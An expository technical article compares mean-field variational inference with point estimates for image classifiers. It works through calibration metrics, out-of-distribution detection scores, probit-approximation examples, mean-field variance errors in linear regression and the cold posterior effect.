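# Mean-field variational inference and point estimates compared on calibration and out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

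## Point estimates, mean-field posteriors and how they are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Ordinary training keeps one good setting of the weights, called a point estimate. Bayesian training instead keeps a probability distribution over settings, because many different settings are compatible with a finite set of labelled pictures. One of the simplest such distributions, the mean-field posterior, gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent.

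Two equally accurate classifiers can differ in how reliable their probabilities are. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A good classifier should also be less confident about images that belong to none of its classes. A mean-field posterior could help with both, because training with noise in the weights may lead to better mean weights, or because the spread around those means may make the final predictions less confident.

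### One setting of the weights

For an image $x$ and weights $w$, the last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x,w)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Maximum likelihood training picks the weights that make the correct labels of the $N$ training images as probable as possible, by maximising $\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$. Once a network labels every training image correctly, doubling all its logits raises the likelihood again, so higher confidence keeps improving the objective even if the network mislabels one new image in ten.

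A prior distribution $p(w)$ over the weights counters that pull. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give the standard account: the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate maximises the log likelihood plus the log prior. Suppose the prior gives each weight a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Its logarithm is $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, so the MAP estimate minimises

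$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{1}{2s^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is an L2 penalty, and a narrower prior makes it stronger. Deep learning code usually averages the loss over the images, which divides the penalty by $N$ as well. With 50,000 training images and $s=1$, the coefficient $\lambda'$ in the usual form $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 0.00002.

Practitioners often call this penalty weight decay, but strictly speaking, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\lambda$ at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent. With learning rate $\alpha$, decay $\lambda$ gives the same steps as an L2 penalty with $\lambda'=\lambda/\alpha$. They are not equivalent for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure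 of that gradient's past size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, applies the decay outside the division, so all weights shrink at the same rate. No single L2 coefficient reproduces AdamW's steps. If the divisors were fixed at values $d_j$, AdamW would correspond to a penalty proportional to $\sum_j d_j w_j^2$, which in Bayesian terms is a Gaussian prior that is tighter for weights with larger gradients. However, such a prior would depend on the training data, and in real training the divisors change at every step.

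AdamW therefore yields a point estimate that is not exactly a MAP estimate, though the discrepancy may be small. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) derives that AdamW's resting points approximately match those of an L2-penalised loss if the decay strength times the size of the weights stays far below 1. However, the derivation follows a single loss function throughout and requires the divisors to shrink in a way that the noise of minibatch training would prevent.

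### A distribution over the weights

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, $p(w\mid D)=p(D\mid w)\,p(w)/p(D)$, where $D$ is the training set. The MAP estimate is the highest point of this distribution. The whole posterior also records how quickly plausibility falls away from that point and whether other good settings exist elsewhere. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, because $p(D)$ is an integral over all the weights at once. Variational inference puts a simpler distribution $q(w)$ in its place and adjusts $q$ until it lies close to the posterior. The mean-field Gaussian is

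$$q(w)=\prod_j \mathcal N(w_j;\ \mu_j,\ \sigma_j^2),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of weight $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ its weight variance. This takes two numbers per weight where a point estimate takes one. The product form leaves out all correlations, so $q$ cannot express that one weight may be high only if another is low.

"Close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The divergence between $q$ and the posterior contains the unknown $p(D)$, but an identity gets around this:

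$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p(w))}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p(w\mid D)).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the last term by the same amount and brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Since the last term is never negative, the ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, the log evidence. Its first term, the expected log likelihood, is the fit to the training labels averaged over weights drawn from $q$. Its second term subtracts a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior. Blundell and colleagues, who learn the means and variances by gradient descent, minimise the negative ELBO and call its two parts the likelihood cost and the complexity cost.

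With the Gaussian prior from before, the complexity cost has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p(w))=\sum_j\left[\frac{\mu_j^2}{2s^2}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{2s^2}-\ln\frac{\sigma_j}{s}-\frac12\right].$$

The part with $\mu_j$ is the same L2 penalty as in the MAP estimate. The part with $\sigma_j$ is smallest at $\sigma_j=s$, so the prior pushes each weight's variance up towards the prior's variance. The likelihood usually favours a smaller variance, because noise on an important weight worsens the fit. A shared prior therefore penalises the means of a mean-field posterior just as it penalises a point estimate, and any difference between them comes from the noise during fitting or from the optimiser.

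In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) multiply the average training loss in the same objective by an adjustable factor. Setting this factor to $N$ gives the ELBO, and a larger value gives a sharper, "cold" posterior.

### Mean-only and averaged predictions

A trained mean-field posterior offers two ways to label an image. The mean-only prediction uses the means as the weights and ignores the variances: $p(y\mid x,\mu)$. The averaged prediction draws $S$ weight settings from $q$, runs the image through the network once with each, and averages the class probabilities:

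$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),\qquad w_s\sim q.$$

The averaging has to happen on the probabilities. Averaging the sampled weights would only lead back to $\mu$.

At test time, the mean-only prediction needs one pass through the network and one stored number per weight, the same as a point estimate. The averaged prediction needs $S$ passes and two stored numbers per weight. Shen and colleagues average over 64 samples, and Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use 100 in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 25.6 million weights, averaging requires 51.2 million stored numbers and 64 or 100 times as much computation per image as a point estimate.

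These two predictions make it possible to measure where a gain comes from. Moving from a point estimate to the mean-only prediction changes only the means, and moving from there to the averaged prediction adds the variances while keeping the means fixed. A gain from the first step may still be due to weight noise, because training also used the variances and could have produced better means as a result.

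The ELBO's likelihood term averages the log probabilities from separate sampled networks, so it does not train the averaged prediction directly. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the averaged prediction does at least as well on a log scale as its sampled networks do on average. However, it is not guaranteed to beat the mean-only prediction.

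### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test images whose most probable class is the correct one, and it ignores confidence. The negative log likelihood (NLL), which takes confidence into account, is the average of $-\ln p(\text{correct class})$ over test images. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Lower values of NLL and the Brier score are better. Some papers, including *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), divide the Brier score by the number of classes and others do not, so values from different papers may be on different scales.

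NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that NLL mixes accuracy and calibration in one number and that single images can dominate it. An image whose correct class gets a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total, as much as 131 correct predictions made at confidence 0.9. A few mislabelled test images can therefore substantially raise the NLL of a confident classifier. The Brier score, with squared errors summed over classes, never exceeds 2 per image.

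The expected calibration error (ECE) sets out to measure calibration alone. It takes the highest class probability for each image as the confidence, sorts the test images into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N_{\text{test}}}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions on a two-class problem, all at confidence 0.9, and 80 are correct. The predictions all fall in one bin with accuracy 0.80, so the calibration gap is 0.10. The mean NLL is $-(0.8\ln 0.9+0.2\ln 0.1)\approx 0.545$, and the 20 errors account for 0.461 of it. If the classifier had given the same labels at confidence 0.8, the gap would be zero and the mean NLL about 0.500.

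| Same 100 labels, 80 correct | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration gap | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| NLL | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Brier score (undivided) | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Overconfidence accounts for about 0.04 of the NLL. The remaining 0.500 arises because the classifier's confidence does not distinguish its 20 errors from its 80 correct predictions, and no uniform change in confidence would remove it.

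ECE alone can mislead, most obviously when a classifier ignores its input. Ovadia and colleagues note that predicting the overall class frequencies for every image is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. With ten equally common classes, this classifier gives each class a probability of 0.1, is right one time in ten, and has an ECE of zero. The problem does show in its NLL, which is high at $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) adds that this risk is greatest when one class is much more frequent than the others, because constant high confidence in that class then looks both well calibrated and accurate.

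Binning can also hide calibration error. The exact calibration error compares each stated probability with the frequency of correct answers at that probability. A finite test set seldom contains the same probability twice, so the estimate has to group nearby probabilities into bins, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that errors of opposite sign can cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example with the predicted probabilities of a single class. Half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.35 and half have 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5 for both. The average score is 0.5, so the measured error is zero, though every score is off by 0.15. That bin is wider than those in common use, but errors can cancel in narrow bins too. If half the images in a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 have confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.62,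 and the other half have confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.88, both averages are 0.75 and the measured error is again zero, though confidence is off by 0.10 in each half.

Sampling noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, their accuracy will vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Because ECE takes absolute values, this variation produces an average gap of about 0.03. The same classifier therefore gets a lower ECE on a larger test set, which Lane lists among seven drawbacks of the metric. Small differences in ECE between papers with different test sets or bin counts thus mean little. ECE is most useful when reported with accuracy and NLL on the same images.

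### Scores for unfamiliar images

Ovadia and colleagues call an image shifted when its appearance differs from the training data but its class is one of the training classes, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. Accuracy, NLL and ECE still apply to shifted images, and ideally confidence falls along with accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the training classes, like a photograph of a mushroom given to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles. It has no correct label, so none of those metrics applies. Researchers call an OOD input near-OOD when its class resembles the training classes, as an unlisted breed of dog would, and far-OOD when it does not.

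The remaining test for OOD inputs is whether they get higher uncertainty scores than familiar images. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. Predictive entropy, $H[\bar p]=-\sum_k \bar p_k\ln \bar p_k$, uses all the class probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable.

For an averaged prediction the entropy splits into two parts:

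$$H[\bar p]=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H[p_s]+I ,$$

where $p_s$ is the prediction with weight sample $w_s$. The first part is the expected entropy, the average entropy of the sampled networks taken one at a time. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it measures how much the sampled networks disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the usual names: total uncertainty on the left, aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data) for the expected entropy, and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about the right model) for the mutual information.

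Suppose two sampled networks both give two classes the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. The predictive entropy is 0.693, all of it expected entropy. If instead one network gives 0.99 to the first class and the other gives 0.99 to the second, the averaged prediction and its entropy are the same, but the expected entropy is only 0.056 and the mutual information is 0.637. For this reason, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that predictive entropy alone cannot always distinguish an ambiguous familiar image from an unfamiliar one.

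Mutual information measures disagreement between sampled networks, so it is zero for every image under a point estimate, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes for its single-model baseline. The same holds for a mean-only prediction. Both need entropy or the highest class probability as their score, so comparing them with sampling methods can mean changing the model and the score together. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), for instance, scores its ordinary softmax network by entropy and its sampling methods by mutual information. A difference in the results could then come from either change, and only a run with entropy for both would settle which.

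Mutual information is also disputed as a measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports several objections from earlier work, including that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. With two classes, for example, complete ignorance can be represented by sampled networks spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, which gives a mutual information of 0.193. The value rises to 0.693 if half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. The paper instead uses predictive variance, the variance of each class probability across weight settings. Predictive variance is specific to the output for one image, unlike weight variance, which describes a weight and is the same for all images.

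The standard summary of OOD detection, whichever uncertainty score is used, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five would not change it, and a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC.

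A user who must act on the score also needs a threshold. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images, so lower is better. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and report the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. The two versions generally give different numbers.

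### The usual rivals

Several methods besides mean-field inference aim to improve a network's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits of a trained network by one number $T$, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out images; in the worked example, $T\approx 1.58$ would turn confidence 0.9 into 0.8 without changing any predicted label. Monte Carlo dropout sets random activations to zero at test time, as dropout does in training, and averages the predictions over many passes. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on a trained MAP estimate and takes its spread from the curvature of the loss at that point. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through late in training. A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting points.

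Shen and colleagues stress that Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and the Laplace approximation all rely on algorithms that minimise the ordinary training loss, even though each has a variational interpretation. The Laplace approximation and SWAG fit a Gaussian after or alongside ordinary training, and this Gaussian does not influence how the weights are trained. In a mean-field posterior trained on the ELBO, the variances affect the means from the first step.

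## Two small models solved by hand: what weight variances do to predictions

In two small models, the averaged prediction has a simple formula, so we can hold the weight means fixed and calculate by hand how changing the variances affects the prediction.

### A binary classifier with an uncertain logit

Take a classifier with two classes and a single logit $a$. The probability of the first class is the sigmoid $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The last layer multiplies features $\phi_j(x)$, the outputs of the layer before it, by weights $w_j$ and adds up the products. If those weights have a mean-field posterior, the logit is Gaussian, with mean and variance

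$$m(x)=\sum_j \mu_j\,\phi_j(x),\qquad v(x)=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(x)^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the predictive variance, measured on the logit. The mean-only prediction is $\sigma(m)$. The averaged prediction is the average of $\sigma(a)$ over the Gaussian, an integral with no closed form. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation that goes back to 1990. It replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, stretched so that both curves have the same slope at zero: $\sigma(a)\approx\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$. The Gaussian average of $\Phi$ is another $\Phi$, and converting back to a sigmoid gives the probit approximation,

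$$\bar p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With $m=4$, the confidence is 0.982 at $v=0$, 0.967 at $v=1$, 0.924 at $v=4$ and about 0.815 at $v=16$. The denominator is never below 1, so variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it. The predicted label therefore stays the same, and any gain in accuracy over a point estimate in this model must come from better means. With three or more classes, or with noise in the hidden layers too, averaging can change the predicted label.

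Lower confidence improves calibration only if the classifier was overconfident. If 98% of the predictions at $m=4$ are correct, the mean-only prediction is already calibrated, and adding a variance of 16 makes the classifier badly underconfident.

### Far from the training data

Suppose the logit comes from a single feature with value 1, whose weight has mean 4 and variance 16. Multiplying the feature by $\delta$ multiplies the mean of the logit by $\delta$ and its variance by $\delta^2$. The point estimate's confidence, $\sigma(4\delta)$, tends to 1. The averaged confidence is

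$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{4\delta}{\sqrt{1+2\pi\delta^2}}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)\approx 0.83 .$$

When $\delta$ is large, each sampled classifier assigns a probability near 1 to one class. For the roughly 16% of samples with a negative weight, it is the other class. The exact limit of the averaged prediction is therefore the share of samples with a positive weight, $\Phi(1)\approx 0.84$, so the probit approximation is off by about 0.01.

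Real networks have the same problem as the point estimate here. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks with the ReLU activation $\max(0,a)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. An input that moves outwards along a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with distance, and the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1. The theorem holds for any number of classes and almost every direction, provided that no region has two classes with identical slopes. Temperature scaling does not help, because the gap still grows without limit after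 division by $T$.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1. To test how much of the problem remains, they scaled up each of a set of random noise images until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. So this kind of overconfidence also occurs on valid images, though the images tested were noise that looks nothing like a photograph.

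Kristiadi and colleagues prove that weight uncertainty puts a ceiling on the confidence. Their theorem concerns a binary ReLU classifier with a Gaussian over its last-layer weights, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Under the probit approximation, the confidence at $\delta x$ has a limit as $\delta$ grows, and this limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

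where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. For a mean-field posterior it is simply the smallest weight variance. A mean of 4 and a variance of 16 give 0.83 again. The Gaussian need not be a good approximation to the posterior, or a posterior at all, so the theorem covers mean-field training as well as the Laplace approximation that the paper mostly uses. A second version covers Gaussians over all layers, but it also replaces the network by a linear approximation around its mean weights.

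The upper bound can be too close to 1 to be useful. With 512 last-layer weights, each with mean 0.5, and a smallest standard deviation of 0.1, the argument of the sigmoid is about 180, so the bound is effectively 1. The actual limit may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

### When every input has the same variance

If $v$ is the same for every input, averaging divides every logit by the same $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$. This is temperature scaling with a temperature set by the posterior instead of by held-out images. A variance of 16 gives $T\approx2.70$, and a variance of about 3.85 gives $T\approx1.58$, which lowered a confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 in the earlier worked example.

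Such a variance can improve or worsen ECE, NLL and the Brier score, but in a binary classifier it cannot change the AUROC, which depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence. Inputs with larger $|m|$ have higher confidence both before and after averaging, so the ranking stays the same. This holds for the exact average as well as the probit approximation, because both increase monotonically with $m$.

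Averaging can change the order only if the variance differs between inputs. Suppose a familiar image and an OOD image both have $m=4$. A point estimate gives both a confidence of 0.982, so it cannot separate them. If the familiar image has $v=1$ and the OOD image has $v=16$, the averaged confidences are 0.967 and 0.815, and the OOD image gets the higher uncertainty score. If the variances are swapped, averaging ranks the pair wrongly.

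With more than two classes, a single temperature can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the other logits are spread out. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 0 and eight very low values, and a second has one logit of 4.5 and nine of 0. The second image has the higher confidence at $T=1$, 0.909 against 0.881, but the lower confidence at $T=2$, 0.513 against 0.731. In the multi-class experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, temperature scaling moved the AUROC on real OOD images by at most 0.004.

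Their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 show the effect of input-dependent variance. A Laplace approximation keeps the MAP weights as its means, so only the variances differ in these comparisons. One version covers only the last layer, and the diagonal version gives every weight in the network an independent Gaussian, as a mean-field posterior does. The OOD inputs are photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000.

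| Method | Mean confidence, CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 97.1% | 62.5% | 0.958 | 0.109 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.4% | 54.6% | 0.961 | 0.100 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.8% | 45.9% | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 88.4% | 43.3% | 0.955 | 0.896 |

On scaled noise, the weight variances turn a useless detector into a good one, as the theory predicts. On the house numbers, the diagonal Gaussian lowers mean confidence by 19 percentage points, while the AUROC falls by 0.003. Most of that drop in confidence resembles a change of temperature, because it affects familiar images too and barely changes the ranking. The noise test also somewhat favors the Bayesian methods, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain the network was on uniform noise.

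In the binary experiments, temperature scaling left the AUROC for scaled noise unchanged at 0.113 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and at 0.505 on two classes of SVHN. On two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised the AUROC from 0.002 to 0.451, although temperature scaling should not change the AUROC when there are only two classes. This probably happened because the computer rounded confidences very close to 1 to exactly 1, and the AUROC counts the resulting ties as half.

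### Linear regression with correlated weights

Whether unfamiliar inputs get the larger variance depends on the directions in which the training data pin down the weights. Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, allows an exact answer. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study the model $y=\theta^\top x+\varepsilon$ with $P$ weights $\theta$, Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of known variance $\sigma^2$, and a prior that gives every weight mean zero and the same precision $\alpha$ (precision is one over variance). For $N$ training inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the exact posterior is Gaussian with covariance

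$$\Sigma=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\alpha I\right)^{-1}.$$

The eigenvectors $v_q$ of the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\delta_q$ is the posterior variance in that direction. Excluding noise, the predictive variance for an input $x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x$.

The best mean-field posterior has exactly the same mean. Its variances satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_p^{2}}=\left[\Sigma^{-1}\right]_{pp}=\sum_{q=1}^{P}\frac{w_{pq}}{\delta_q},\qquad w_{pq}=(v_q^\top e_p)^2,$$

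where $e_p$ is the axis of weight $p$ and the coefficients $w_{pq}$ add up to 1. Each weight variance is thus a weighted harmonic mean of the exact eigenvalues, or equivalently one over the curvature of the loss along that weight. A harmonic mean lies close to its smallest entries, so one tightly determined direction can shrink the variances of all the weights that take part in it.

Take two weights, a prior precision of 1, and training inputs that all lie along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, where they contribute a precision of 20. The exact posterior precision matrix is

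$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

The posterior precision matrix has eigenvalues 21 along the data and 1 at right angles to them, so the exact variances are $1/21\approx0.048$ and 1. The data determine the sum of the weights well but give no information about their difference. If one weight is too high, the other is too low by about the same amount, so predictions along the data hardly change. A mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent and cannot represent this correlation. It gives both weights a variance of $1/11\approx0.091$, so its variance is $1/11$ in every direction.

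Compared with the exact posterior, the mean-field posterior has too small a variance for each weight (0.091 against 0.524) and for predictions at right angles to the data (0.091 against 1). Along the data, where familiar inputs lie, its predictive variance is too large by a factor of $21/11\approx1.9$. Its predictive variance also cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs of the same length, whereas under the exact posterior the two variances differ by a factor of 21.

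If the training inputs had lain along one of the two axes, the weights would have been uncorrelated in the exact posterior, and the mean-field posterior would have matched it.

With 1,024 weights and the same data precision of 20 along $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt{1024}$, each weight's precision is $1+20/1024\approx1.02$, so the mean-field variance is about 0.98 in every direction. The exact variance along the data direction is still $1/21$. The mean-field posterior has the correct mean, but its variance is barely below the prior variance of 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that in this setting the mean-field predictive variance tends to the prior's as the number of weights grows.

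The table shows how these errors affect the expected NLL when the noise variance is 0.1, inputs have length 1, and outcomes are drawn from the exact posterior's predictions. All four rows have the same mean, so every difference in NLL comes from the variance.

| Predictor | Variance along the data | NLL, familiar | Variance at right angles | NLL, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.048 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
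| Point estimate | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 5.27 |
| Mean-field, 2 weights | 0.091 | 0.48 | 0.091 | 2.97 |
| Mean-field, 1,024 weights | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.47 |

With two weights, the mean-field posterior beats the point estimate on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With 1,024 weights, it does far worse than the point estimate on familiar inputs, because the point estimate's variance of zero is much closer to the exact value of $1/21$ than the mean-field variance of 0.98 is. It does well on unfamiliar inputs only because it is still close to the prior, which happens to be correct for those inputs.

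### Two general results and the best temperature

Odgers and colleagues show that the errors in the example have to balance. Let $R(v_q)$ be the mean-field predictive variance divided by the exact one for an input along the eigenvector $v_q$. Their Lemma 3.6 states that

$$\frac1P\sum_{q=1}^{P}R(v_q)=1 .$$

In the two-weight example the ratios are $21/11$ and $1/11$, and their average is 1. With 1,024 weights, one ratio is about 20.6 and the other 1,023 are about 0.98. A posterior can therefore be slightly too certain in many directions and far too uncertain in a few.

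Theorem 3.7 shows that the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. The exact average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(P-\alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma\right)$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the individual weights' variances. The mean-field average has the same form, with the mean-field covariance in place of $\Sigma$. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean with the same coefficients, so the mean-field trace is no larger than the exact one. Because the trace is subtracted, underestimating the weight variances makes predictions on the training inputs too uncertain on average.

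A temperature can correct this for only one kind of input at a time. In this model, tempering the posterior multiplies every mean-field variance by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged. With two weights, $T=11/21\approx0.52$ gives the exact variance for inputs in the direction of the data, and $T=11$ gives it for inputs at right angles to the data. With 1,024 weights, the two values are about 0.049 and 1.02.

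Odgers and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several real regression datasets. They passed the inputs through 500 fixed nonlinear functions, fitted a linear model to the outputs, and searched for the temperature at which mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. They created OOD test inputs by sorting each dataset by one feature and holding out one end. For training inputs and familiar test inputs, the best temperature was below 1 on every dataset and by every measure of distance they tried. The best temperature for OOD inputs was always higher than for familiar ones, and often above 1. A temperature tuned on familiar data can therefore make OOD predictions too certain.

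These theorems hold for linear regression with Gaussian noise and the same prior for every weight. Nobody has proved them for deep classifiers. The paper's only evidence for neural networks is one comparison on a one-dimensional regression task, using networks trained with IVON, a recent mean-field optimiser. The network with 512 units per layer had visibly wider uncertainty bands over the training data than the one with 16. The paper describes this result as preliminary. It also notes that deep networks tend to have losses that are steep in a few directions and nearly flat in most, which is the condition that makes the effect severe in the linear model.

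### The cold posterior effect

Researchers knew that cooling improves Bayesian neural networks years before anyone derived the effect for a mean-field linear model. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, named it the cold posterior effect. They raised the whole posterior to the power $1/T$ and sampled from it with a noisy form of gradient descent. For a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, the true posterior at $T=1$ predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Accuracy and NLL improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and an average over samples at $T=0.0001$ still beat the single network. ECE and the Brier score improved too. A text classifier trained on film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

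Their samples did not come from a mean-field posterior, but variational work showed the same pattern. Wenzel and colleagues collected earlier papers that had multiplied the KL term of the ELBO by factors from 0.5 down to 0.00001 because this improved predictions. This change, usually called tempering, differs from cooling because it strengthens the likelihood and leaves the prior as it is. Odgers and colleagues stress that tempering shifts the means even in linear regression, while cooling changes only the variances. A smaller KL factor may therefore improve predictions because the prior constrains the means less.

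The effect is a problem for Bayesian methods because, with a correct model, the exact posterior at $T=1$ should give the best predictions on average. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that the prior, the likelihood or both must be wrong, and interprets the effect as a sign of underfitting. This reasoning assumes an accurate posterior. The linear example shows that, with a mean-field approximation, a cold posterior can predict better than the one at $T=1$ even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right.

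Wenzel and colleagues spent much of their paper testing whether poor sampling caused the effect. On small networks with artificial data, where $T=1$ is optimal by construction, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a much slower method that draws from the exact posterior if run for long enough. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They found more fault with their standard Gaussian prior, because networks drawn from it assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is implausible as a prior belief. However, the effect persisted at every prior variance they tried and grew with the depth and width of the network.

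Data augmentation is another possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Training code routinely flips and crops each picture at random, so the network trains on many versions of it, but the likelihood counts them as one observation. The posterior may then give the data too little weight, and cooling would compensate. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a ResNet-20 without augmentation. They obtained near-optimal performance at $T=1$ and called the effect largely an artifact of augmentation. Augmentation cannot be the only cause, because the film-review classifier of Wenzel and colleagues used none and still benefited from cooling.

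A third account attributes the effect to the likelihood. Image benchmarks tend to include only pictures on which human labellers agree, so each label is more reliable than the model assumes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) compared this account with those based on priors and augmentation, and reproduced the effect with each factor alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) adds that the conditions for the effect have been hard to identify. For example, data-dependent priors seem to weaken it in small models and strengthen it in large ones.

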